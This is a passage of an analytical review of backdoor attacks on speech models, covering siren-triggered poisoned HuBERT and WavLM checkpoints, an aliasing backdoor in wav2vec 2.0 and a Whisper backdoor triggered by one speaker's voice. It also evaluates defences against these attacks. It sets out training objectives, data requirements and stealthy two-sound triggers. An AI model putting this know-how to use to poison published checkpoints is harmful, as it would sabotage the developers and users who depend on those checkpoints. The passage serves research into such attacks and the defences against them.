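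The results on IEMOCAP are more convincing. After retraining on that dataset, the click produced "angry" 11.4 or 13.9 percent of the time, about the same as in a clean system, and accuracy was close to the clean system's or better. Retraining the top 15 layers was enough. The results on the two datasets differed possibly because the system already performed well on CREMA-D, so further training there made only small changes to the weights. On IEMOCAP it started at 19.8 percent accuracy, and the larger errors would have caused larger changes.

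The 43.6 percent success rate on IEMOCAP before retraining probably overstates how well the backdoor transferred. A system that mislabels four out of five clips may label many of them "angry" even without a click, and the comparison with a clean system trained on IEMOCAP doesn't account for that.

Retraining on IEMOCAP also reduced accuracy on CREMA-D to between 21 and 23 percent, not far above guessing. Fortier and colleagues describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. This matters little to a developer who only needs the new task. But it makes the low attack success on CREMA-D poor evidence that the backdoor has gone, because the system has largely lost the ability to recognise emotions in those recordings.

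The researchers call fine-tuning a limited defence because it requires extra training and data the developer knows is clean. They also tested it only against a backdoor that was not designed to withstand retraining.

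## HuBERT and WavLM checkpoints poisoned before publication

Three of Fortier and colleagues' four backdoors disappeared when they took an encoder poisoned for a single task and reused it in a cleanly trained system. Yun and colleagues designed their attack on published checkpoints to work for any task the victim uses the encoder for.

The study covers nine tasks and the base versions of HuBERT and WavLM. The poisoned HuBERT worked almost normally on ordinary recordings, but all nine systems built on it performed much worse when a siren sounded in the background. The researchers did not test wav2vec 2.0 or Whisper.

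### One vector for every recording with a siren

An attacker who doesn't know the downstream task can't choose a false answer for it, but every task depends on the encoder producing different vectors for different recordings. If "yes" and "no" produce the same vectors, neither a keyword spotter nor a transcriber can tell them apart.

Yun and colleagues therefore trained the encoder to produce nearly the same vectors for every recording that contains the trigger. They minimised the sum of two terms:

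$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa \cdot D(\hat{o}, v) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here $\hat{o}$ denotes the vectors that one layer of the encoder produces for a recording with the trigger, $v$ is a fixed vector, and $D$ is a distance that grows with the angle between them. Reducing $D$ pushes the vectors for all such recordings towards $v$, which contains no information about the words or the speaker. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$ is HuBERT's pretraining loss for predicting the cluster labels of masked frames, computed on recordings without the trigger. It keeps the encoder useful on those recordings. The constant $\kappa$ sets the balance between the two terms.

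With this backdoor, an attacker can make a transcriber fail but can't make it write "shut down".

The choice of $v$ hardly matters. When the researchers chose $v$ at random, the siren still raised the word error rate to 92–97 percent. A defender therefore can't find the backdoor by looking for one known vector.

Keeping the encoder useful is harder. Yun and colleagues tested a method adapted from text encoders that also sends triggered inputs to a fixed vector, but preserves ordinary performance by keeping the other vectors close to those of the clean model. Even with the best settings they found, this method raised the word error rate on ordinary speech from 11.4 to 14.2 percent, and the siren raised it only to 59.4 percent. Their own method, which continues the original pretraining task, left the error rate on ordinary speech at 11.4 percent and raised it to 98.4 percent with the siren.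 Continuing that task seems to let the encoder change more while staying useful.

Fixed vectors have also worked as targets outside text and speech. In *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues attacked models that identify wireless devices from small imperfections in their radio signals. They gave each of several triggers its own vector so that different triggers would lead to different wrong answers. The paper contains no evidence about speech.

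### What the attacker needs

The attack requires no labelled speech and no access to the encoder's pretraining data. Public checkpoints usually omit the cluster labels used in pretraining, but an attacker can approximate them by clustering the encoder's vectors. In a separate test, an attacker with the original data and labels did only slightly more damage, so keeping them private offers little protection.

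Yun and colleagues used about 115 hours of unlabelled speech to plant the backdoor. When they used half as much, the siren raised the word error rate to 81.6 percent. When they used a quarter, it raised the rate to only 25.4 percent. Even the full 115 hours is small compared with what pretraining requires, and that much English speech is easy to find.

Their attacker may have had an advantage, though, because the 115 hours came from the same source as HuBERT's training data, even though the recordings don't overlap. The 115 hours were from Libri-Light and HuBERT had learned from LibriSpeech. Hsu and colleagues explain that both collections come from LibriVox, a project in which volunteers read books aloud. An attacker with only phone calls or interviews might find it harder to preserve ordinary performance, but the study doesn't test this.

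### The SUPERB recipe

For eight of the nine tasks, the researchers followed an existing recipe for reusing an encoder. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *SUPERB*, introduced it as part of a benchmark that compares speech encoders on the same tasks under the same conditions. The encoder stays frozen throughout. A recording passes through it once, and the recipe combines the outputs of all $L$ layers into one vector per frame:

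$$\tilde{h}_t = w_1 h_t^{1} + w_2 h_t^{2} + \cdots + w_L h_t^{L}$$

Here $h_t^{l}$ is the vector for frame $t$ at layer $l$, and training sets the weights $w_1$ to $w_L$ separately for each task. A small head then turns the combined vectors into an answer. For emotions, keywords, intents and speaker identity, the head only averages the vectors over time and applies one linear layer. According to *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), which revisits the benchmark with newer models, only the layer weights and the head change during training.

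Yang and colleagues froze the encoder because updating it usually takes a lot of computing power, and because a simple head makes it easier to see how good the encoder's vectors are. The recipe was not meant to defend against poisoned checkpoints and offers no protection against them.

The weighted sum makes the attack slightly harder. When Yun and colleagues planted the backdoor at the last layer, the siren still ruined transcription, which uses only that layer. But emotion recognition stayed at 63.1 percent, and speaker identification fell only from 76.1 to 74.3 percent, because the heads for those tasks could still use the earlier layers. Planting the backdoor deeper inside the encoder affected all nine tasks, since each layer passes its output to the next.

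### Nine tasks with and without the siren

The researchers pretrained their own copy of HuBERT on LibriSpeech to have the labels for testing a better-informed attacker. They compared this clean checkpoint with a poisoned version. In the main tests, the speech had ten times the power of the siren (a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels), and the siren started at a random point.

| Task | Measure | Clean checkpoint | Clean, with siren | Poisoned checkpoint | Poisoned, with siren |
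|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Word error rate (lower is better) | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Phoneme recognition | Phoneme error rate (lower is better) | 5.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Keyword spotting | Accuracy | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Intent classification | Accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| English-to-German translation | BLEU (higher is better) | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
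| Emotion recognition | Accuracy | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Speaker identification | Accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Speaker verification | Equal error rate (lower is better) | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Speaker diarization | Diarization error rate (lower is better) | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |

Phoneme error rate is like word error rate, but it counts mistakes in phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. BLEU scores how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100. Diarization means working out who is speaking when.

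The column for the clean checkpoint with the siren shows that the backdoor causes most of the damage. The siren raised the word error rate by 3 points in the clean system and by 87 points in the poisoned one. A system that output no words would have a word error rate of 100 percent, so the poisoned system transcribed almost nothing correctly.

Fortier and colleagues had to repeat their click throughout a recording to replace its transcript. Here, a single siren covering only part of the recording ruined the whole transcript, which shows that a short sound can affect distant frames if the attacker trains the encoder for that purpose. But ruining a transcript is also easier than replacing it with a particular sentence.

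The figure of 6.6 percent for intent classification is possible if each command has three labels (an action, an object and a location), as Yang and colleagues describe, because there are then many more than three possible answers. Yun and colleagues describe the task as a choice between three categories, which guessing would get right a third of the time.

Keyword spotting and emotion recognition did not fail completely. Guessing among four emotions would be right about 25 percent of the time, so the 34.7 percent accuracy on emotion recognition suggests that some information still gets through. It may come from the layers below the backdoor, which the weighted sum includes.

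On two tasks, the poisoned encoder did worse on recordings with a siren than a system with no encoder did on recordings without one. Yang and colleagues also trained heads directly on the energy in each frequency band, and these gave an equal error rate of 9.6 percent for speaker verification and a diarization error rate of 10.1 percent. The poisoned encoder's rates were 31.3 and 25.3 percent.

### Would a siren open a voice-controlled lock?

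The verification result is hard to apply to the lock in the researchers' scenario. A verification system compares two recordings and accepts the speaker if they are similar enough. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects the right person. Guessing would give 50 percent. The lock instead has a fixed threshold, which its maker chose without considering sirens.

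The result may depend on which recordings contain the siren. If only the attempt to open the lock contains it, the vectors should differ from those of the owner's stored recording, and the lock would probably stay shut for everyone. If the stored recording also contains a siren, the vectors for two different people might be similar. A rate of 31.3 percent shows that verification has become unreliable, but not that an attacker could open the lock.

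### The cost for speaker identification

Yun and colleagues describe ordinary performance as preserved, and for most tasks the difference is under 1.5 points. The exception is speaker identification, which fell from 81.9 to 76.9 percent on audio without the siren. It fell further in checkpoints poisoned with other triggers, to 74.1 percent for a flute, 72.9 percent for an oboe, and 70.2 percent for a dog's bark.

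This is probably because the attack disturbs the lower layers, which WavLM's developers found contain much of the information about the speaker. When Yun and colleagues planted the backdoor near the bottom of the Transformer, speaker identification accuracy on ordinary recordings dropped to about 33 percent. Speaker verification hardly changed. Its head is a larger network, so it may have been able to use speaker information that the single linear layer for identification couldn't.

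A developer can check for this loss by comparing a checkpoint's speaker identification accuracy with published results. Yang and colleagues reported 81.4 percent for the original HuBERT Base, close to the 81.9 percent that Yun and colleagues got from their clean copy. The same recipe would give about 77 percent with the siren version of the poisoned checkpoint and 70 percent with the bark version.

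A gap of 4 or 5 points doesn't prove tampering, since the clean copy's accuracy on emotion recognition was 3 points below the published score. If the attacker presents the checkpoint as a new and improved model, there may be no published score to compare it with. Even so, a drop of 11 points on one task while the others look normal would be a good reason to investigate.

### What "survives fine-tuning" means

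Yun and colleagues write that their backdoors survive fine-tuning. In eight of the nine tasks, however, the encoder stayed frozen, as the benchmark requires, while the head learned from clean data, so the training could not have changed the backdoor.

This includes translation, which follows the recipe in *SUPERB-SG* (Tsai, Chang and colleagues, 2022), an extension of the benchmark. The recipe trains a small Transformer on top of the frozen encoder, using about 426 hours of English speech with German translations. Training on this clean data did not remove the backdoor, and the siren still reduced the BLEU score to 0.9.

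Only the transcription task tests whether the backdoor survives changes to the encoder. For this task, the researchers used HuBERT's original fine-tuning setup, which updates the Transformer but not the convolutional layers. After 25,000 updates on ten hours of labelled speech, the backdoor was still almost fully effective, with a word error rate of 98.4 percent.

That is good evidence that brief fine-tuning doesn't remove this backdoor from a transcription system. For the other tasks, the study kept the encoder frozen. That is a realistic way to use a checkpoint, but the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning the encoder for emotion recognition or speaker verification.

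Yun and colleagues consider this less important because developers don't usually train the whole encoder for tasks other than transcription. However, *A Fine-tuned Wav2vec 2.0/HuBERT Benchmark For Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) fine-tunes wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT to recognize emotions, verify speakers and understand spoken commands. Yang and colleagues also describe fine-tuning an encoder and keeping it frozen as two common ways to use it.

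### WavLM, quieter sirens and two-part triggers

The attack worked about as well on WavLM. With the siren, the word error rate was 98.7 percent, and accuracy was 25.0 percent for keywords, 4.7 percent for intent and 3.1 percent for speaker identification. WavLM was pretrained to follow a speaker through background noise, but this didn't protect it from an attacker who could retrain its weights.

Poisoning lowered WavLM's ordinary performance a little more than HuBERT's on some tasks. On translation without a siren, the poisoned WavLM scored 14.5 BLEU, compared with 16.3 for the clean one, while poisoning did not lower HuBERT's score.

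On HuBERT, the flute, the oboe and the bark disrupted transcription about as much as the siren did, with word error rates between 96.0 and 99.7 percent. They disrupted speaker verification less, with equal error rates between 15.6 and 19.1 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for the siren.

The backdoor also worked with a much quieter siren. When the speech had 100 times the siren's power during both planting and testing, the word error rate was 93.4 percent and speaker identification accuracy was 1.4 percent. Keyword accuracy was 47.4 percent, so the quieter siren disrupted some tasks less than others. With the same siren, the clean checkpoint's word error rate was 12.3 percent, less than one point above its rate without a siren.

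If a siren triggers a backdoor, the first passing ambulance might expose it. To test whether an attacker could avoid this, the researchers trained a HuBERT checkpoint to respond only to a beep followed by a bark.

| Sound added to the speech | Word error rate, clean checkpoint | Word error rate, poisoned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Beep | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| Bark | 18.6% | 14.9% |
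| Bark, then beep | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Beep, then bark | 14.2% | 81.9% |

With any of the other sounds, the poisoned system did slightly better than the clean one. It had probably learned to handle beeps and barks because its training included them as near misses or as noise. A developer who played everyday sounds to a suspect encoder one at a time, looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, would miss this trigger. Testing every ordered pair would take far longer.

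The trade-off for the attacker is a less effective trigger, since the model still transcribed about a fifth of the words correctly. The researchers tested the combination only on transcription and don't report how precisely one sound has to follow the other.

### Playing the siren through a loudspeaker

Most of the experiments added the siren to the audio file. Yun and colleagues also played 204 recordings through a tablet's loudspeaker and recorded them with a laptop one metre away. The siren came either from the same loudspeaker as the speech or from a second loudspeaker on the opposite side of the laptop. The second setup is closer to a real attack.

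| Recording | Word error rate, clean checkpoint | Word error rate, poisoned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, original file | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| Speech with siren, original file | 13.8% | 99.9% |
| Speech through a loudspeaker | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Speech and siren through one loudspeaker | 25.1% | 80.7% |
| Speech and siren through two loudspeakers | 24.8% | 82.7% |

With a one-second siren as the trigger, more than 80 percent of the transcribed words were wrong. This is stronger evidence of a practical threat than any of the digital results, because the trigger still worked after being played through a loudspeaker in a room and recorded by a microphone.

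The researchers also made the siren louder, adjusting it to sound about as loud as the speech. In the main digital tests, it had a tenth of the speech's power. Playing the siren raised the clean system's word error rate by about 10 points too, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 56 to 58 points of the final error rate. A person nearby would hear a siren this loud, though they might not connect it with the failure.

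The test covers one room, one distance and one task. Speaker identification was more sensitive to the digital siren than transcription was, but nobody has tested speaker identification through a loudspeaker. None of the reported tests used a different siren, so it's unclear how often real emergency vehicles would trigger the backdoor by accident.

### Removing neurons and dropping frames

Yun and colleagues tried three defences, all on transcription. One was fine-pruning, which removes neurons that ordinary recordings hardly activate. The assumption is that a backdoor relies on these otherwise idle neurons, so removing them should do the model little harm.

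| Neurons removed | Word error rate without the siren | Word error rate with the siren |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% |

Removing 60 percent of the neurons weakened the backdoor considerably but also doubled the errors on ordinary speech. The steady rise in errors suggests that HuBERT has few idle neurons. The backdoor probably shares neurons with ordinary speech processing, because both terms of the training objective act on the same layers at the same time.

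Another defence deletes a fixed share of the audio frames before the encoder processes them, in the hope of breaking up the trigger.

| Frames dropped | Word error rate without the siren | Word error rate with the siren |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 17.8% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 39.7% | 99.1% |
| 40% | 83.2% | 99.7% |

Dropping 40 percent of the frames made ordinary speech nearly unusable and left the backdoor intact. The filter cannot identify which frames contain the siren, so enough of the siren always remains to activate the backdoor.

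A filter that looks for non-speech sounds, such as the one Bartolini and colleagues used against their horns and finger snaps, would better identify where to cut. But their sounds mostly came before or after the speech, while this siren overlaps with it, so cutting it out would also remove the words spoken at the same time. Software that separates a voice from background noise might do better and would be worth testing.

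The researchers also considered defences designed for poisoned image and text encoders, but rejected them because they look for a backdoor with a target class, which this one doesn't have.

### Training the encoder for longer

The third defence was to keep fine-tuning the encoder and the head together on clean, labelled speech. Yun and colleagues increased the number of updates from 25,000 to 80,000 and used four times as much audio per update, which made training take about 12.8 times as long. They also varied the amount of labelled speech from 10 to 100 hours.

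This worked much better than pruning and frame dropping. With 80 hours or more, it brought the word error rate with the siren below 20 percent without damaging ordinary transcription as they had.

Even at a rate just below 20 percent, some of the remaining errors may come from what is left of the backdoor. The clean checkpoint's rate with the siren was 14.4 percent after only ten hours of labelled speech, and it would probably be lower after 80.

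An attacker can partly offset longer fine-tuning by planting the backdoor with more speech. When the researchers used about 200 hours instead of 100, the backdoor regained some of its effect against developers with up to 60 hours of labelled data, but weakened again when they had more. Unlabelled English speech is not hard to get, but nobody has tested whether using thousands of hours would make the backdoor last longer still.

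Eighty hours of transcribed speech is easy to get for English audiobooks, since LibriSpeech alone has 960, but for many other uses developers have less. Tsai and colleagues' benchmark provides 21.5 hours of training speech for Mexican Spanish, 31.2 for Mandarin, 30.7 for Arabic and 16.7 for spontaneous American English. The acted emotion datasets that Huang, Xie and Zhang used contain less than two hours each. People download pretrained encoders largely because they have little labelled data, so this defence is hardest to use for the people who most depend on those encoders.

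Yun and colleagues make a similar point about its cost and add that it has to be repeated for every task. The repetition may be unnecessary, because a developer could perhaps fine-tune a suspect encoder once on 80 hours of transcribed English and then use it for other tasks. The study doesn't test this approach, which might damage other abilities, such as recognising speakers.

### Earlier attacks on pretrained speech encoders

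Attacks on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT that work across tasks predate this backdoor. *Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (2021) describes attacks on both encoders under the SUPERB recipe, by an attacker with no access to the head. These attacks use adversarial inputs, recordings altered to exploit mistakes that an unmodified model already makes. The encoder is clean, so downloading it from a trusted source would not prevent these attacks.

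Attacks that poison the encoder itself began with images. *BadEncoder* (2021) plants backdoors that make an image classifier output a chosen class, with a different trigger for each class. It can attack several tasks at once, but the attacker has to pick the tasks and classes beforehand. Yun and colleagues' attack doesn't require this.

One earlier attack on a speech encoder managed to get chosen answers without knowing the task. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, tested it mostly on images but also on the base version of wav2vec 2.0. (Yun and colleagues cite the paper under the name of its second author, Lee.)

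Aliasing happens when a system samples a signal too rarely. At 8,000 readings per second, a 5,000-hertz tone produces the same readings as a 3,000-hertz tone, and nothing later in the system can distinguish them. Audio equipment prevents this by removing high frequencies before sampling. The convolutional layers at the front of wav2vec 2.0 also reduce the number of readings, from 16,000 per second to about 50 vectors, but they have no such safeguard.

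Wei and colleagues altered the filters in one of these layers to strengthen the aliasing in a way they could exploit. The layer still gave roughly the right output for ordinary recordings, but someone who knew the altered filters could compute noise that, when added to a recording, made the layer's output resemble that of a completely different recording. Planting the backdoor took minutes and required no training data.

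To test it, they fine-tuned the altered wav2vec 2.0 on TIMIT, a small dataset of read English sentences. They then added computed noise to nine songs so that the system would transcribe them as commands such as "open my door". The attack succeeded 93 percent of the time. On ordinary speech the word error rate was 17.8 percent, compared with 16.6 percent for a system built on the clean encoder.

The attack is less practical than a siren because the attacker has to compute new noise for each combination of song and command, and needs control over the audio that the system receives. The noise was also prominent, with about 1.6 times the power of the song. Wei and colleagues say it sounds like poor transmission quality and doesn't reveal the hidden command.

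It's unclear how much of the 93 percent comes from the backdoor, because noise computed in this way can also fool clean models. In one of the image experiments, it succeeded 31.9 percent of the time without the backdoor and 98.9 percent with it. The researchers report no such comparison for speech.

Wei and colleagues also say their backdoor survives fine-tuning. In their image experiments, it still worked after they updated the whole network. For speech, however, they followed wav2vec 2.0's official instructions with a "frozen encoder part", which probably means the convolutional layers. If so, fine-tuning could not have changed the backdoor, because it is in those layers. Long training weakened the siren backdoor, but it would probably not weaken this one if the developer followed the usual recipes for wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, which never update those layers.

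## Whisper trained to misbehave for one speaker

In *You Are the Trigger*, published in October 2026, Krčo, Dodd, Romov and de Montjoye of Imperial College London trained Whisper to write "I am hacked" whenever one particular person speaks and to transcribe everyone else normally. To set off a backdoor tied to a horn, a click or a siren, someone has to get that sound into the recording. With this backdoor, the target only has to talk, and the attacker doesn't have to be nearby or know when it happens.

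The attacker needs control over the model's fine-tuning, for example as an insider or as the provider of the checkpoint. They also need a few recordings of the target, which are easy to find for a politician or a chief executive. The attack then relies on the victim using the checkpoint as delivered.

### Speaker identity in Whisper's encoder

A transcriber should write the same words whoever says them, so one might expect Whisper's encoder to discard the speaker's identity. Researchers can test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the encoder's vectors while the encoder stays frozen. If $\bar{h}$ is the average of a recording's frame vectors at one layer, the probe computes

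$$\text{scores} = W\bar{h} + b$$

and picks the speaker with the highest score. Training sets only $W$ and $b$. The probe can do very little by itself, so high accuracy means that the vectors already contain the speaker's identity in an easily usable form.

A probe on the last encoder layer of Whisper-medium could tell the target speaker from others with about 98 percent accuracy. Krčo and colleagues take this as evidence that speaker identity survives Whisper's original training. But both models they probed had already been through backdoor training, which may have added some of the information about the speaker.

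Unmodified models are better evidence. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to tell 20 Mandarin speakers apart, where guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. On Whisper-base, the probe was right 92.0 percent of the time at the last of six encoder layers and 97.5 percent at the third. Probes on the last layers of WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 were right about 95 percent of the time, so Whisper isn't unusual in keeping information about who is speaking.

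Whisper's encoder also contains information about other properties of the voice. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) used probes on Whisper-large-v3 to identify the speaker's gender with 94.6 percent accuracy and distinguish four English accents with 97.0 percent accuracy. Both probes worked best in the later part of the encoder. In *Whisper-PMFA*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the encoder of Whisper-large-v2 to verify speakers. Its equal error rate was 1.42 percent, compared with 1.88 and 2.00 percent for two networks designed for that task. A modest amount of further training can evidently make a transcription model good at recognizing who is speaking.

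Whisper seems to keep these cues deeper in the network than some other encoders do. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) found that accent was easiest to read about 60 percent of the way through Whisper-medium's encoder, but less than 30 percent of the way through the large HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 models. The paper suggests that Whisper's training on several tasks benefits from information about the voice. Stuhlmann and Saxer (2025) plotted the vectors of ten speakers in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper*. By the last layer, the speakers overlapped heavily in wav2vec 2.0 but still formed recognisable groups in Whisper.

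Information can still be present despite overlap in a plot, as Zhou and colleagues' 95 percent for wav2vec 2.0 shows. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports that at the last layer of Whisper-large-v2, recordings in different speaking styles had almost identical vectors by one common measure of similarity, yet a probe could still identify the style about 83 percent of the time. A probe can use a small but consistent difference, and a backdoor may be able to as well.

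### Training in two stages

The first stage makes voices easier to tell apart. The researchers attached a temporary speaker classifier to the encoder and trained the model to transcribe 251 audiobook readers and identify them at the same time. The classifier resembles a probe, except that training it also changed the encoder's weights. They then removed the classifier, so the finished model has the same components as an ordinary Whisper. This stage doesn't involve the target, so an attacker can reuse the resulting model for any number of targets.

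In the second stage, the model learns from recordings of the target paired with the false transcript and recordings of other people paired with correct ones. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. Her recordings consisted of two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program.

They tested the backdoor only on real recordings, from sessions kept out of training. This matters because Ye, Mao and colleagues' backdoor, which also used artificial copies of a voice, never activated on real recordings of the person. Adding cloned speech to the two minutes of real speech raised attack success on Whisper-medium from 72.6 to 90.2 percent. Using four or six minutes of real speech instead of two made almost no difference.

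The first stage was unnecessary for a fixed phrase. Spending the same total amount of training on the second stage alone gave a success rate of 84.9 percent, about the same as the 83.5 percent for both stages in that comparison. (The main results give 90.2 percent for what appears to be the same two-stage set-up.) However, skipping the first stage raised the word error rate on audiobooks from 4.2 to 5.4 percent and caused a few more false positives.

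An attacker could therefore plant this backdoor without adding a speaker classifier to the training, perhaps just by publishing a mislabelled dataset. However, the researchers also chose how often the target's clips appeared in training, and a dataset's publisher controls that only if the victim uses the dataset unchanged.

### Results for Judi Dench's voice

Besides Whisper-medium, the researchers attacked the transcriber Parakeet and two speech language models, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B and 7B. Parakeet was trained on 64,000 hours of English speech, according to its model card, NVIDIA's *parakeet ctc 0.6b*. Its encoder is a Conformer, which combines the Transformer's design with convolutional layers. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes how the Qwen models' audio encoder started from Whisper-large-v3 and was trained further.

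The table gives the average over three training runs, followed by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the runs differed.

| Model | Attack success | False positives on other celebrities | False positives on FLEURS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% ± 14.3 | 1.7% ± 2.9 | 0.0% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% ± 1.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% ± 13.7 | 3.8% ± 1.3 | 26.1% ± 25.4 |
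| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% ± 5.4 | 3.8% ± 1.3 | 19.5% ± 5.1 |

FLEURS is a benchmark of people reading sentences aloud, and the models were not trained on it. Since the target is an exact phrase, essentially all of the successes in the first column are due to the backdoor.

The average of 90.2 percent for Whisper includes one much weaker run. Since no run can exceed 100 percent, three runs with this average and spread must include one at about 74 percent and two between about 97 and 100. The false positive figures, from a test on 80 clips of other speakers, are consistent with one run that misfired on four clips and two that never misfired. An attacker can train several models and publish the best, so the higher results are more relevant to the risk than the average.

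The backdoor worked on Parakeet 97.0 percent of the time, even though Parakeet has no decoder that writes a transcript one token at a time. It chooses a token or a blank for each frame and assembles the text from those choices. In the attack on robot commands, Whisper's decoder could build up the false phrase from the words it had already written, which Parakeet can't do.

The Qwen models are poor at limiting the backdoor to one person. FLEURS has no recordings of Judi Dench, yet they wrote the phrase for about a fifth to a quarter of its recordings. A backdoor that fires this often would soon attract attention. The researchers suggest that the written prompt weakens the effect of the voice and that the second training stage overwrites part of what the models learned earlier.

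### Four other speakers and three sizes of Whisper

The attack was much less successful with other voices. On Whisper-medium, it succeeded 49.9 percent of the time for Dev Patel, 53.2 percent for Naomi Watts, 61.5 percent for Ryan Gosling and 67.7 percent for Michael Sheen. The runs for Patel varied most, with a standard deviation of 25.1 points. Dench's 90.2 percent is closer to a best case than a typical result. Five speakers are too few to show which kinds of voice make good triggers.

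The researchers also attacked more models with the same four speakers:

| Target | Whisper-small | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large | Parakeet | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 66.1% | 54.9% | 96.0% | 80.8% | 41.8% | 8.5% |
| Sheen | 15.9% | 70.6% | 91.7% | 38.1% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| Watts | 6.0% | 48.5% | 70.7% | 74.1% | 50.9% | 43.1% |
| Gosling | 15.5% | 65.2% | 88.7% | 54.6% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
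| Average | 25.9% | 59.8% | 86.8% | 61.9% | 32.0% | 20.5% |

Larger versions of Whisper were easier to backdoor for every speaker except Patel, for whom the small version was easier to backdoor than the medium one. For Dench, the attack on Whisper-large reached 99.5 percent. This is a problem for developers, who often choose the largest model they can run because it transcribes best.

Size had no such effect among the Qwen models. The 7B version did worse on average than the 3B version, and the newer Qwen3-Omni, with 30 billion weights, did worse still at 18.0 percent. The extra weights in these models are mostly in the language model, so encoder size may matter more than total model size. But the Qwen2.5 encoder comes from Whisper-large-v3, and the attack was far weaker on the Qwen2.5 models than on Whisper-large, so encoder size can't fully explain the difference.

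The results for the 7B model also show that testing a single target speaker can be misleading. With Dench as the target, the model appears slightly more vulnerable than Whisper-medium, but its average across the other four speakers is about a third of Whisper-medium's.

### Similar voices

Random celebrities are an easy test of false positives because most of them sound nothing like the target. For a harder test, the researchers chose the speakers whose voices speaker recognition software rated closest to the target's, and speakers with the same gender or accent. For each target, they took 20 clips from each of 16 people in each group.

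The backdoor for Naomi Watts was the least selective. On Whisper-medium, it fired for 10.9 percent of the clips from the closest voices, and ten of the 16 people set it off at least once. Dench's backdoor misfired on 2.8 percent of this group's clips on Whisper-medium and 7.2 percent on Whisper-large, where it also succeeded more often. Michael Sheen's backdoor almost never misfired.

A few people accounted for many of the false positives. On Whisper-large, all 22 false positives among speakers with Dench's accent came from two people. They had contributed 40 clips, so more than half of their clips set off a backdoor meant for someone else. The group average of 7 percent understates the risk to those two. The similarity scores are a poor predictor of who will be affected, since some people with similar voices never triggered the backdoor.

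### Noise, echo and telephone lines

On Whisper-medium, Dench's voice still worked as a trigger in poor recordings, though less reliably. Added noise reduced attack success from 90.2 to 81.4 percent, and moderate echo reduced it to 83.5 percent. Limiting the audio to the frequencies that a traditional telephone line carries, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, reduced it to 53.2 percent.

The runs behind that last average have a standard deviation of 49 points, which is possible only if one run scored almost zero and another almost 100 percent. Training the same model on the same target can apparently produce either a backdoor that depends on high frequencies or one that doesn't.

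The researchers suggest that some of the cues the backdoor uses are outside the telephone band. When Zhou and colleagues gave a classifier only frequencies above that band, from 4,000 to 8,000 hertz, it still identified the speaker in 89.3 percent of clips from 100 English speakers.

### The cost in ordinary transcription

The backdoor made Whisper noticeably worse at normal transcription, especially on FLEURS. The table shows word error rates before and after the attack for Dench.

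| Model | LibriSpeech | FLEURS | VoxPopuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 3.5% → 4.2% | 6.69% → 13.24% | 12.5% → 16.2% |
| Parakeet | 2.4% → 3.1% | 9.2% → 10.3% | 13.1% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 3.5% → 3.9% | 5.9% → 30.9% | 13.8% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 5.8% → 1.9% | 9.9% → 26.3% | 12.9% → 10.4% |

LibriSpeech is the least informative of the three benchmarks because the first training stage used other recordings from the same collection. That probably explains why the 7B model improved on it.

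For the Qwen models, false positives account for nearly all of the damage on FLEURS. A clip whose whole transcript becomes "I am hacked" has a word error rate of about 100 percent. If this happens to 26 percent of the clips and the rest are as accurate as before, the 3B model's overall rate should be

$$0.26 \times 100\% + 0.74 \times 5.9\% \approx 30\%$$

The measured rate was 30.9 percent. The same calculation for the 7B model gives about 27 percent, against a measured 26.3.

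Whisper never wrote the phrase on FLEURS, so something else nearly doubled its errors. The increase was similar for all five targets, which suggests that the choice of target speaker didn't cause it. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of recordings may have made Whisper less accurate on other material. It may also have changed how Whisper formats text, for instance by spelling out numbers, which can count as errors. Fine-tuning another copy on the same recordings with only correct transcripts would show how much of the increase comes from the backdoor and how much from the extra training, but the paper reports no such test.

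A developer who compared this checkpoint with the original Whisper-medium on FLEURS would see a large difference in error rate, but could easily overlook the 0.7-point increase on audiobooks. Parakeet is more worrying because the attack on it succeeded more often and raised its error rate by at most 1.6 points on any benchmark.

### Changing what the target said

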